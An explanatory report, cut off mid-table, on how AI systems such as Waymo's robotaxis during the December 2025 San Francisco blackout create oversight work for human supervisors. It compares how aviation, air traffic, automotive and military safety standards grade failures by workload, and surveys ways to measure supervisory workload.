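# Assurance requirements for AI systems that shift oversight work onto human supervisors

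## What does it mean for an AI system to shift oversight work onto people?

An AI system shifts oversight work onto people when its design or behaviour increases the time and attention needed to supervise it. Designers of many AI systems rely on human supervisors to catch the system's mistakes. For example, a radiologist reviews a scan on which a program has marked a suspected bleed, or a remote worker answers a query from a driverless taxi. The system largely determines how much work supervision takes, through the number of queries and alarms it sends, the amount of output it produces and how hard that output is to check. Supervisors have limited time and attention, so past some point they can no longer do the work well and the safeguard weakens, often just when the system is failing.

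Engineers use *assurance* to mean planned work that produces evidence to justify confidence that a system meets its safety requirements. An assurance requirement on oversight work would oblige a developer to show how much work a system gives its supervisors and that they can handle it.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., according to its January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). Waymo designed these cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a request to a remote assistance agent, a person at one of the company's centres, to confirm that it is safe to go. The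 car then waits for the agent's answer, which usually comes promptly.

This arrangement worked for about five hours. Some signals had failed by noon, but the filing records no notable trouble through the early afternoon. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at intersections. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to an active fire, according to messages that the San Francisco Chronicle obtained and Mass Transit (2026) published. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began, and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

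Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area during those eleven hours. That is the regulator's general measure of stoppages, and Waymo points out that it includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, which is consistent with the 63 manual retrievals that SFCTA, the county transportation authority, listed after a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA also wrote of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars in the area, so that figure appears to be the number of stops. Waymo's public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings therefore went well, and a small share caused the harm. According to SFCTA, at least three cars hindered emergency services,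 delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the outage.

Waymo says a "concentrated spike" in requests produced a backlog. The company had written the confirmation rule out of caution during its early deployment, and said afterwards that it was refining the rule to match its current scale. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* instead attributes the problem to the cars losing their mobile connection when the power failed. Waymo's filing does not mention a lost connection, and at the hearing the company blamed an excess of requests, so the backlog is the better-supported explanation, though both could have happened that night. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and, in an interview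 with Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure".

Emergency responders also lost time. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported from the hearing that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one emergency worker waited 53 minutes on hold. Police officers helped clear cars from at least four intersections. Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* quoted Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, complaining that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance". Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that it did not want this to become the normal remedy.

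### Workload, capacity and correlated demand

An *overseer* is a person whom an organisation has assigned to monitor an AI system, judge its outputs and intervene when needed. Waymo's remote agents are overseers, at least for the questions that reach them, but the police officers are not, because nobody had assigned them the job. This is one way an operator's records can omit work that its system creates, since the work falls on people the operator neither pays nor counts. An *escalation* is a request from an AI system, or from a monitor watching it, for a person to decide or act, such as the confirmation requests at dark signals.

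*Oversight workload* is the time and attention that supervising a system demands from an overseer. *Oversight capacity* is the workload that the available overseers can carry while still detecting and correcting errors at the required rate. A team that clears its queue by approving everything has not shown that it has this capacity, because overseers may stop catching errors before their queue starts to grow.

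In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent, according to a company post on remote assistance by Waymo (2026). This ratio is not specific to the night of the outage, and it does not show how many agents a city in trouble can draw on. SFCTA noted that company representatives at the March hearing declined to give the ratio of remote operators to fleet. Senator Markey's office (2026) found "a stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance across the industry.

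Sharing a few people among many machines makes sense as long as the machines need help at different times. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, each car sends one request every four hours on average, at random moments. Requests then arrive at about 3.3 a minute, and more than eight arrive in fewer than one minute out of a hundred, so a staff that can answer eight a minute will almost never fall behind. But if a single event makes every car send a request within the same ten minutes, 80 requests arrive each minute, ten times what the same staff can answer. This is *correlated demand*, in which many systems need human attention at the same time for the same reason, and an average taken over a quiet month would not reveal it.

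The waiting cars can also make each other's problems worse. In San Francisco, some robotaxis blocked others, and clearing such a blockage may require freeing particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. An agent who handles each car separately can't easily do that, so requests take longer to resolve as well as arriving faster.

### Three sources of oversight work

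Some oversight work is planned. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that analyses head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review those flags and interpret the images before deciding on treatment. The hospital knows about this *routine checking* in advance and can set aside time for it.

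People have further work to do when the system fails. If the same tool starts giving wrong results for one group of patients, radiologists have to override its output case by case, and a clinical lead has to suspend its use for the affected conditions, inform the technical team and report to the vendor. They have to do this *failure work* at little notice, in addition to the ordinary reading of scans.

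The remaining source is easier to overlook. A system can run exactly as its designers intended and still produce more material to check, or harder material, than they allowed for. We can call the result *surplus checking*. In the San Francisco case, the cars that stopped at dark signals and waited for an answer were following their instructions, but the number of cars had grown, and then the number of dark signals rose in one evening. An engineer looking for broken parts or incorrect code might have found nothing to repair, so a safety analysis that starts from a list of malfunctions can miss the problem. The line between surplus checking and malfunction is blurry, though, since a car that cannot tell whether to cross has arguably failed in some sense.

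Too little work can also impair a monitor. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. That overseer may have plenty of time and still miss a critical event. A developer who removes every request to the supervisor might therefore replace overload with inattention.

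### The language of safety engineering

The power cut illustrates some terms that safety engineers use for such situations. A *hazard* is a situation that could lead to harm, such as a driverless car standing in a live intersection. A *failure condition* is the state of the whole system, including people, that results from one or more failures or errors. In San Francisco, that state included the queue of requests that the agents could not clear in time and the dispatchers on hold, as well as the cars at the dark signals.

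*Severity* is how bad the effects of a failure condition are. The same queue can make a passenger late getting home and delay a patient's ambulance by 40 minutes, but the ambulance delay is more severe. A *severity class* is a grade of severity that sets how rare the condition must be and how much assurance the developer must provide. Aviation regulators count added work for the crew when they assign a severity class.

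A *safety requirement* states, precisely enough to test, what a system must do or must never do to keep a hazard acceptably rare or mild. "No car stays in an intersection for more than a stated number of seconds while it waits for a remote answer" would qualify, but "The car behaves cautiously at dark signals" would be too vague. Assurance for the first requirement might include simulating a citywide blackout and measuring how often cars request help and how long they wait. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by this and other evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

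Whether Waymo owes anyone such an argument is disputed. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman said that regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Waymo told the California commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address, since the cars had coped in the vast majority of situations and the company had already identified improvements. The share of good crossings supports Waymo's position on the driving, but it has little bearing on Cummings's point, which concerns the small share of cases in which a person has to respond.

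### What overload takes away from an overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a person must meet to do that. The overseer must have *causal power*, meaning that some available action would change the system or its effects. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including which risk is imminent and what would avert it. *Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and follow it through, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack. Finally, the overseer must have *fitting intentions*, which means wanting to reduce the risk. An overseer is effective only if all four conditions hold, though each is a matter of degree and the amount needed varies with the job.

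The same paper has a table of factors that help or hinder each condition, based on an interpretation of existing research rather than a new experiment. Time pressure, as in a sudden surge of work, undermines epistemic access (knowledge of the situation) and causal power. Exhaustion, which a month of overwork can bring on, also undermines epistemic access, along with self-control and fitting intentions.

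The December surge fits the time-pressure pattern. Agents could do nothing about a car until they reached its request, so the queue took away their causal power over the cars that were waiting. Their powers were already limited. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that agents advise the car but do not steer it, and that only a US-based Event Response Team could move a stopped vehicle. The agents' epistemic access suffered too. The most urgent thing to know that evening was which cars were blocking fire trucks, but the people who knew were on hold or were passing locations to the chief executive through the mayor. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents were careless or unwilling, and better motivation would not have shortened the queue.

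### Safer on paper

The central difficulty for any assurance requirement in this area is that a developer can make a system look safer on paper by assigning a person to catch its errors. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system makes a harmful error in one case out of a hundred, and the developer adds a human reviewer and assumes the reviewer will catch nine errors in ten. The calculated rate of uncaught errors falls tenfold, to one per thousand cases, although the software has not changed. If the reviewer catches only three in ten when the queue is long, the true rate at those times is seven per thousand. The whole improvement depends on the assumed catch rate, which the system's own demands can lower by making the reviewer tired or hurried. Automation bias, people's tendency to follow automated output instead of doing their own checking, can also lower the catch rate.

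Shifting oversight work onto people can also shift blame onto them. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. They note that individual overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or employers. The account of Sterz and colleagues shows why this is unfair. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome exactly when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer whose queue of cases deprives them of causal power and epistemic access is therefore not morally responsible for the errors they miss, even if their job description assigns them that responsibility.

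Relying on people to catch errors can still be reasonable. Human operators sometimes catch what automation misses, and Waymo's confirmation rule began as a precaution that, by the company's account, worked in smaller outages. Since then, the company has mostly worked on managing requests rather than increasing its capacity to answer them. An internal alert now fires when requests about dead signals suddenly increase, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests. SFCTA reports that company representatives would not say when they would increase operational capacity. Fewer requests should shorten the queue in the next blackout, but more cars will cross dark intersections without a person confirming that it is safe. For those crossings, the evidence of safety has to come from the driving software alone.

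## How do existing safety standards grade a failure by the work it gives people?

Civil aviation explicitly grades failures by the work they give people. Before a manufacturer can sell a large passenger aeroplane in the United States, it must show the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that serious failures of the aeroplane's systems will be rare. A failure can count as serious just because it gives the pilots too much to do. Air traffic authorities apply a similar scale to controllers. The main safety standards for cars and for US military equipment also consider the human operator, but they grade how much control the person has, and extra work alone does not raise the grade.

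### The US rule for transport aeroplanes

Section 25.4 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions*, describes major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions, and section 25.1309 sets how rare each must be. The FAA introduced section 25.4 and revised section 25.1309 in a final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. Both regulations are binding. The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one accepted way to comply, but a manufacturer may propose another.

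The manufacturer begins with a *functional hazard assessment*. Its engineers list each system's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned, alone or together with others. They describe the effects on the aeroplane, the flight crew and everyone else, and give each effect a class. Each class has its own probability limit and assurance level.

| Class | Effect on the flight crew | Permitted average probability per flight hour | Usual development assurance level |
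|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on workload | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight increase in workload | About 1 in 1,000 or less (for reference only) | D |
| Major | Physical discomfort, or a significant increase in workload or in conditions impairing efficiency | About 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Hazardous | Physical distress, or "excessive workload such that the flightcrew cannot be relied upon" to do their tasks accurately or completely | About 1 in 10 million or less | B |
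| Catastrophic | Fatalities or incapacitation | About 1 in 1 billion or less | A |

The limits apply to each failure condition separately. A hypothetical fleet of 500 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 37.5 million hours. Over that time, a single major condition at its limit would occur about 375 times and a hazardous one about four times, while a catastrophic one would have roughly a 4% chance of occurring. The limits are deliberately approximate because engineers seldom know failure rates precisely. The FAA accepts a calculated value up to twice the limit for a major condition and up to three times the limit for a hazardous or catastrophic one.

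Probability calculations suit parts that wear out or break at random, but are much less useful for mistakes in requirements or software, which are present from the first day. The FAA notes that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible, so developers rely on *development assurance* to find and correct such mistakes. The letters in the last column come from ARP4754, an industry guideline that the agency recognises, and determine how much of this work a function needs. DO-178C, the companion standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. A function whose failure would overload the crew therefore needs far more scrutiny than one whose failure would slightly inconvenience them, even if neither failure would injure anyone.

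### Where the numbers come from

In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of those accidents, so they set a target of one systems-related accident in ten million hours. They later assumed that an aeroplane had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion hours. The FAA has kept these values because aeroplanes designed to them have had an acceptable record. The agency's history of the numbers includes no similar calculation of how often a crew may be overloaded.

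The US figures now match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), but the written rules differed for two decades. EASA had a separate hazardous class from 2003, while the older US rule put everything between minor and catastrophic into one band, with permitted probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. The US rule therefore allowed an overload that made the crew unreliable to be a hundred times as frequent as the European rule did. The difference was smaller in practice because the FAA had accepted the finer division for more than a decade when manufacturers asked to use it, according to its 2022 proposal for the new rule, also titled *System Safety Assessments*.

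The one remaining difference in wording is that the US definition of hazardous covers serious or fatal injuries to a small number of "persons", while the European one refers to "occupants". Industry groups asked the FAA to use "occupants", but it refused because it wanted to include people outside the aeroplane. It also pointed out that, under EASA's own guidance, assessors should also consider those people.

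### Why a failure that injures nobody can be severe

Each definition joins its effects with "or", so any one effect is enough to meet it. A failure that harms no passengers is still hazardous if it leaves the pilots too busy to be relied on.

Workload affects the grade because pilots are part of the aeroplane's protection against whatever happens next. The major and hazardous categories both cover failures that reduce the crew's ability to cope with adverse conditions, and the FAA tells manufacturers to consider added workload that would affect how the crew handles later failures. Suppose a fault removes the autopilot and half the displays on a clear afternoon. The pilots fly by hand, compare the remaining instruments and land safely. If a fire warning had come on during the approach, they might have missed it. The grade reflects the crew's reduced ability to handle another problem, even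 if none occurs.

The permitted rates are consistent with this reasoning. If a hazardous overload occurs once in ten million flight hours, and in one of every hundred overloads something else goes wrong that the crew cannot handle, then accidents of this kind happen once in a billion hours, which is the catastrophic limit. The FAA gives no such derivation, and the one-in-a-hundred figure is my assumption. But the agency does expect a manufacturer to show that the aeroplane and crew would have enough capability left to stop a hazardous condition from becoming catastrophic.

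### Air traffic control

Air traffic controllers can lose margin in the same way, while handling many aircraft at once. The Air Traffic Organization, which runs US air traffic control, manages such risks under the FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026). Staff describe the system, identify its hazards, and then analyse, assess and treat the risk of each. According to the manual, the organisation used to look for risk mainly by checking whether an operation had followed the rules and kept aircraft far enough apart, but operations that complied with the rules have sometimes introduced risk. A controller with too much traffic may still follow every rule and keep aircraft far enough apart, so checking only for compliance could miss the overload.

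Guidance from EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body for European air traffic management, includes a *Severity Classification Scheme* with five classes, from 1 (accidents) to 5 (no immediate effect on safety). One indicator of severity is the workload, stress and working conditions of controllers and pilots. Their abilities are "slightly impaired" in class 4 and "significantly impaired" in class 3. They are "unable to perform their tasks effectively" in class 2 and "cannot perform their tasks at all" in class 1. Workload can therefore indicate even the most severe class. The US aeroplane rule refers to workload only in categories up to hazardous, and it classes a failure as catastrophic only if the failure would cause multiple deaths or prevent a safe flight and landing.

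The European scheme also has indicators for exposure and recovery. A hazard that affects one aircraft points to class 4, while one that affects every aircraft in the area of responsibility points to class 1. For recovery, assessors compare how fast the situation develops with how long people need to notice, diagnose and respond to it. *Identification of Hazard Effects*, a companion document, explains that such factors show how much control staff have over the situation. The San Francisco power cut would score high on the number of vehicles affected, even though most individual stops were minor.

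These indicators will often suggest different severity classes. The *Severity Classification Scheme* advises assessors to start from the most severe one and record the other results, though it warns that this may be too cautious. If assessors cannot agree, they should record their differing views, because the disagreement often comes from unstated assumptions about the system.

### Cars and military systems

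ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. Assessors rate each malfunction on how badly it could hurt someone, how often the vehicle is in a situation where that could happen, and *controllability*, the ability of the driver or other people to avoid the harm by reacting in time. A malfunction is "simply controllable" (C1) if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, "normally controllable" (C2) if at least 90% could, and "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3) if fewer could. Together, the three ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, with D the most demanding. For a potentially fatal malfunction in a common driving situation, C1 leads to level B, C2 to level C and C3 to level D.

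Controllability is graded by a percentage, whereas the aviation rule uses an adjective, but the percentage is hard to establish. The standard's guidance mentions tests with 20 drivers. If all 20 succeed, an engineer can be 95% confident that at least 85% of drivers would. Showing 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 drivers with no failures, so engineers often have to rely on expert judgement for the easiest category.

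MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's system safety standard, grades software by its authority. In category 1, software controls hazardous equipment and nobody has a chance to intervene. In category 2, an independent safeguard has time to act, or the software's display requires the operator to act immediately to prevent an accident. In category 3, a person has to complete the software's command, or the system has several independent protections. Category 4 software provides safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act to avoid an accident. Category 5 software has no safety role. Engineers combine the category with the severity of the possible accident to decide how rigorously to analyse and test the software. The severity scale covers death, injury, environmental damage and financial loss, but not operator workload.

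### One failure under four schemes

To see the differences, imagine a monitoring computer that starts giving a false warning every few seconds. For ten minutes its operator must check each one, falls behind on other tasks and can't pick out a genuine warning. Then a colleague switches the computer off, and nobody is injured. The grades below are illustrative, and real assessors would need much more detail.

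| Scheme | Setting | Likely grade | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aeroplane rule | Cockpit | Hazardous: 1 in 10 million flight hours, level B | Can anyone still rely on the crew? |
| EUROCONTROL scheme | Control centre | Class 2 on workload, possibly class 1 if all traffic is exposed | How impaired are the controllers, and how many aircraft are exposed? |
| ISO 26262 | Car on a motorway | Level C, if a distracted driver could crash fatally and at least 90% would avoid it | What share of drivers would avoid the crash? |
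| MIL-STD-882E | Weapon system whose genuine warnings need immediate action to prevent a death | Control category 2, highest level of rigour | How much authority does the software have? |

The first two schemes count the flood of warnings as damage in itself. Under ISO 26262, an assessor has to connect the warnings to a crash, and the workload matters only to the extent that it makes drivers less likely to avoid that crash. The grade drops if nearly all drivers would ignore the warnings and keep driving.

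Under MIL-STD-882E, the number of false warnings does not affect the software's category. The software would be in category 2 even if it gave only one false warning a year. If it only offered information, and no operator action was needed to prevent an accident, it would drop to category 4 and need less rigour, although its operator could be just as overloaded. This is a reasonable way to grade the authority of software, but it would miss a system that has little authority and creates a lot of checking for people.

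The aviation rule grades a failure as more severe if it adds to the crew's work, but the grade can be lower if the crew can recognise the failure and limit its effects. The FAA allows manufacturers to count such a response as an alleviating factor, provided they do not use it as a substitute for sound design. The grade can therefore depend heavily on what the manufacturer assumes the pilots will do.

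### What the grade rests on

Neither section 25.4 nor the circular defines a "significant" increase in workload by a number, and the rule does not name any of the scales researchers use to measure workload. The FAA describes the classification of failure conditions as necessarily qualitative. Whether an increase is "significant" is therefore a matter of judgement, and that judgement decides between limits that differ by a factor of a hundred. The precise calculation that follows cannot correct a wrong classification.

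Canada's regulator proposed firmer wording during the rulemaking. The definition of "major" would include failures where control requires "considerable pilot compensation", and the definition of "hazardous" would refer to "intense" compensation. Test pilots use these phrases on the Cooper-Harper scale, a ten-point rating of how hard an aeroplane is to handle. The FAA declined, saying that the definitions already covered crew workload and that a change would make them differ from the European text. The Canadian wording would have tied the classes to an established rating, but only for the effort of flying the aeroplane, not for other work such as reading alarms.

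The assumptions about human responses are a greater difficulty. When a safety analysis depends on the crew doing something, the FAA advises the manufacturer to verify that the warning will appear, that the pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Specialists judge whether these conditions are met, using simulator or flight tests in complex cases. If the warning is recognisable and the required actions do not cause excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the crew will perform them satisfactorily. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. In effect, once a response passes the review, the analysis makes no allowance for the occasional crew that gets it wrong.

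Workload also adds up across failures that engineers may have assessed separately. The FAA warns that several minor or major failure conditions can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination, and that their number may affect how well a crew performs. It also tells manufacturers to assess nuisance alerts, and to treat the loss of a failure warning as a major condition unless they can show otherwise.

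### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two accidents showed what can happen when these assumptions are wrong. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both aeroplanes were Boeing 737 MAXs with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. On each flight, faulty readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed control to the first officer.

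In its safety assessment, Boeing graded an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. It assumed that pilots would quickly notice the resulting movement, counter it with the usual controls and, if it continued, follow an existing procedure to switch off the electric trim. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded that these assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect. They also found that the assumptions had made reliance on a single sensor seem acceptable. If Boeing had graded the failure as catastrophic, it could not have used that design, because no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

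The US National Transportation Safety Board examined the assumed responses in September 2019. Boeing had tested them in a simulator that reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the sensor fault that caused it in the accidents. That fault also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the accident crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. The board concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, rather than the assumed four.

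The workload wording would have allowed a higher grade. A crew facing so many simultaneous alerts that it cannot be relied on fits the hazardous definition, and the actual outcome was catastrophic. The mistake was that Boeing's assessors graded a description of the failure that left out much of the work it would create. A more exact definition of "significant" would probably not have helped, because the description would still have omitted the alerts.

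Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. When a manufacturer significantly changes an existing type of airliner, as Boeing did with the MAX, section 115 requires a safety assessment that considers "realistic pilot response times". The manufacturer must give the FAA the data and assumptions behind the assessment, and update it after later significant changes. The act also provides for a review of the FAA's requirements and guidance on flight-deck human factors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.

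How much this changes is uncertain. In its 2022 proposal, the FAA said section 1309 already required such assessments for all design changes affecting systems. The old regulation expressly listed crew warnings and corrective action among the things to consider. The agency proposed moving that list into the circular because the list didn't fully describe how to comply, and the 2024 circular includes those items as guidance. The circular also advises manufacturers to work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all, which is the case that mattered most on the MAX.

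The clearest gain is that a regulator can now see an assumed response time and challenge it, although the circular gives no standard time to compare it with. When the FAA made its proposal, it was still researching how pilots respond to failures and said it might use the results to update its guidance.

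## How is supervisory workload measured, and when is it too high?

Under the US aeroplane rule, a failure's class can depend on whether the extra work it gives the crew is "significant", but engineers have no agreed way to measure this. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies report on air traffic control, observes that mental workload has an obvious everyday meaning but has been hard to define precisely. Some authors use the term for the demands of the task, and others for the effort a person makes to meet them, the person's performance, or the body's response.

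How workload is measured depends on how it is defined. Researchers ask people how hard they are working, give them a second task to see how much attention is left over, record signals such as heart rate, or time how long they are busy. These methods can give different results for the same hour of work, so a workload limit means little without a specified method.

### Asking the overseer

The most widely used questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers published in 1988. After a task, a person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Each scale runs from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from "Good" to "Poor", so a higher number always means a heavier load (Hertzum, 2021). The person then picks which scale mattered more to the workload in each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number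 of times the person picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, researchers multiply each rating by its weight, add the results and divide by 15.

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives the "raw" TLX. Suppose an overseer of AI agents rates time pressure at 90, mental demand at 80, effort at 70, frustration at 55, performance at 40 and physical demand at 5. The raw score is about 57. If the overseer's choices give these scales weights of 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 and 0, the weighted score is about 74. The raw score is lower because physical demand, which hardly matters at a desk, counts for a sixth of it. If a requirement set a TLX limit of 60, this job would meet it on the raw score but exceed it on the weighted score. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) acknowledges that earlier studies found the two versions highly correlated in some cases, but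 defends the full procedure because the averages can differ greatly in others.

Averaging the ratings is open to question because it assumes that the step from 20 to 30 on frustration is worth as much as the step from 70 to 80 on time pressure. If the ratings only put experiences in order, as "hard" and "harder" do, the average has no clear meaning. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* raises this problem and notes that nobody had investigated what kind of measurement the scores are, despite their widespread use. *Design Matters* (2025) also warns that researchers draw the scales and round the answers in different ways, which may bias results. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a review page for scales used in research on people and robots, credits the index with a clear definition of workload but scores its development at only 38% on a checklist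 of good practice.

Test pilots often use the Bedford scale, which focuses on *spare capacity*, the attention a person has left for anything else. It is adapted from the Cooper-Harper scale for aircraft handling. The pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions about whether the task could be completed, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. The answers narrow the choice to a few ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. At 3, the pilot has enough spare capacity for all desirable additional tasks, at 6 there is little left, and at 10 the pilot has abandoned the task. The scale suits oversight well because overseers contribute to safety largely by being able to deal with one more problem. But a pilot who has not yet faced that problem has to guess how much capacity it would take.

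People usually fill in both scales after the task, when five bad minutes may no longer stand out in an otherwise tolerable hour. With *instantaneous self-assessment*, which British air traffic researchers developed, a controller presses one of five keys every couple of minutes to rate their workload from under-used to overloaded. Researchers can then match the ratings to the traffic at the time. But the prompts add interruptions, and an overloaded controller may not answer them, so a missing answer can matter more than a high rating.

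### Measuring spare attention

Researchers can also test spare capacity directly by adding a second task. If people do worse at mental arithmetic while supervising one system than while supervising another, the first system is probably taking more of their attention. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* describes an experiment in which people did arithmetic while driving a robot by remote control. They completed many more sums and drove marginally better with the more autonomous of two control schemes. The difference was statistically significant with very few participants.

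Measuring workload with a second task works only if people put the main task first. Someone who enjoys arithmetic may neglect the robot to do sums, and the experimenter would mistake the good scores for a light workload. The second task also has to compete for the same kind of attention as the main one. Spoken sums reveal little about the workload of a supervisor who has too much to watch but little to listen to. An artificial task would distract supervisors from safety work in live operations, so experimenters mostly use this method in simulators. A real but less urgent duty, such as answering routine messages, can replace the artificial task.

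Bodily signals can indicate workload without requiring the overseer to answer questions. Under mental load, pupils tend to widen and the interval between heartbeats tends to vary less, and the brain's electrical activity changes. Because these signals are continuous, they can catch a short peak that a questionnaire would miss. However, pupils also respond to light, and heartbeat responds to caffeine, exertion and fear. People differ so much that researchers usually need a resting baseline for each person. According to Olsen and Goodrich, eye trackers can distinguish some states by where people look, but they are hard to deploy in many places where robots are useful. Employees may also object to an employer recording their heartbeat all day.

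### The search for a red line

Human-factors researchers use the term *red line* for the workload beyond which performance becomes unacceptable. Several people have looked for a single questionnaire score that marks it. In 1988, Gary Reid and Herbert Colle suggested a score of about 40 on the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, a 100-point rating of time pressure, mental effort and stress. That score does not apply to NASA-TLX, which has different scales.

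Researchers have mostly collected reference values for NASA-TLX. Grier's *How High is High?* compiled more than a thousand overall scores from over 200 publications. The median was close to 50, and the middle half lay between roughly 37 and 60. Hertzum did a similar analysis for clinicians, with separate values for each dimension of workload. These meta-analyses can show that a job's score is unusually high, but a typical score isn't necessarily safe. Half of all published tasks score above the median by definition, and many were laboratory exercises in which mistakes had no consequences. To find the score at which workload becomes too high, researchers would have to plot scores against errors for the same task, and that threshold could differ between tasks.

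Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens showed in 1988 that workload ratings also do not always track performance. People who try harder may perform better but report a heavier load. Adding a second task tends to raise ratings more than making a single task harder, even when the harder task reduces performance more. An assessor who compared two oversight systems by ratings alone might therefore reject the one with several easy duties and accept the one whose only duty is too difficult.

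Low workload ratings alongside poor performance are more dangerous for oversight than high ratings alongside acceptable performance. A supervisor who approves everything without reading it may honestly report a low workload. Ratings are still worth collecting because they can show that supervisors are getting acceptable results only through effort they can't sustain. But a low rating doesn't show whether errors are getting through.

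### Utilisation and fan-out

*Utilisation* is the share of an overseer's available time spent on oversight tasks. An overseer who spends 42 minutes of an hour answering requests has a utilisation of 0.7, or 70%. *Fan-out* is the number of systems one person can supervise at once. Research on robots has linked the two measures.

Olsen and Goodrich start from the time a robot can run by itself before its performance drops below an acceptable level, the *neglect time*. The *interaction time* is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again. Take a robot with a neglect time of 28 minutes and an interaction time of 2. Each cycle lasts 30 minutes and uses 2 minutes of the operator's time, or one-fifteenth of it, so fifteen such robots would use it all:

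fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Here the fan-out is 28/2 + 1 = 15. The extra one is the robot the operator is handling while the others run. If the operator has fewer robots than the fan-out, utilisation is the number of robots divided by the fan-out. An operator supervising the full fan-out is therefore busy every second, so the formula gives a theoretical maximum and is a poor staffing plan.

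Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. They first measured neglect time by placing robots at random and waiting for them to get stuck. This failed because the result was much longer than the time operators actually left the robots alone. Operators stepped in early when they saw dead ends coming, and they gave the robots short, safe goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to *activity time*, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They then gave operators more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were active on average.

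Some paid participants put in little effort, so the researchers had people race in groups of eight for cash prizes. Each person had 18 robots and ten targets. "Simple" robots stopped at any obstacle, "bounce" robots tried to slide past it, and "plan" robots worked out a route around the obstacles they could see.

| Robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Fan-out, 35% obstacles, low-resolution display |
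|---|---|---|---|
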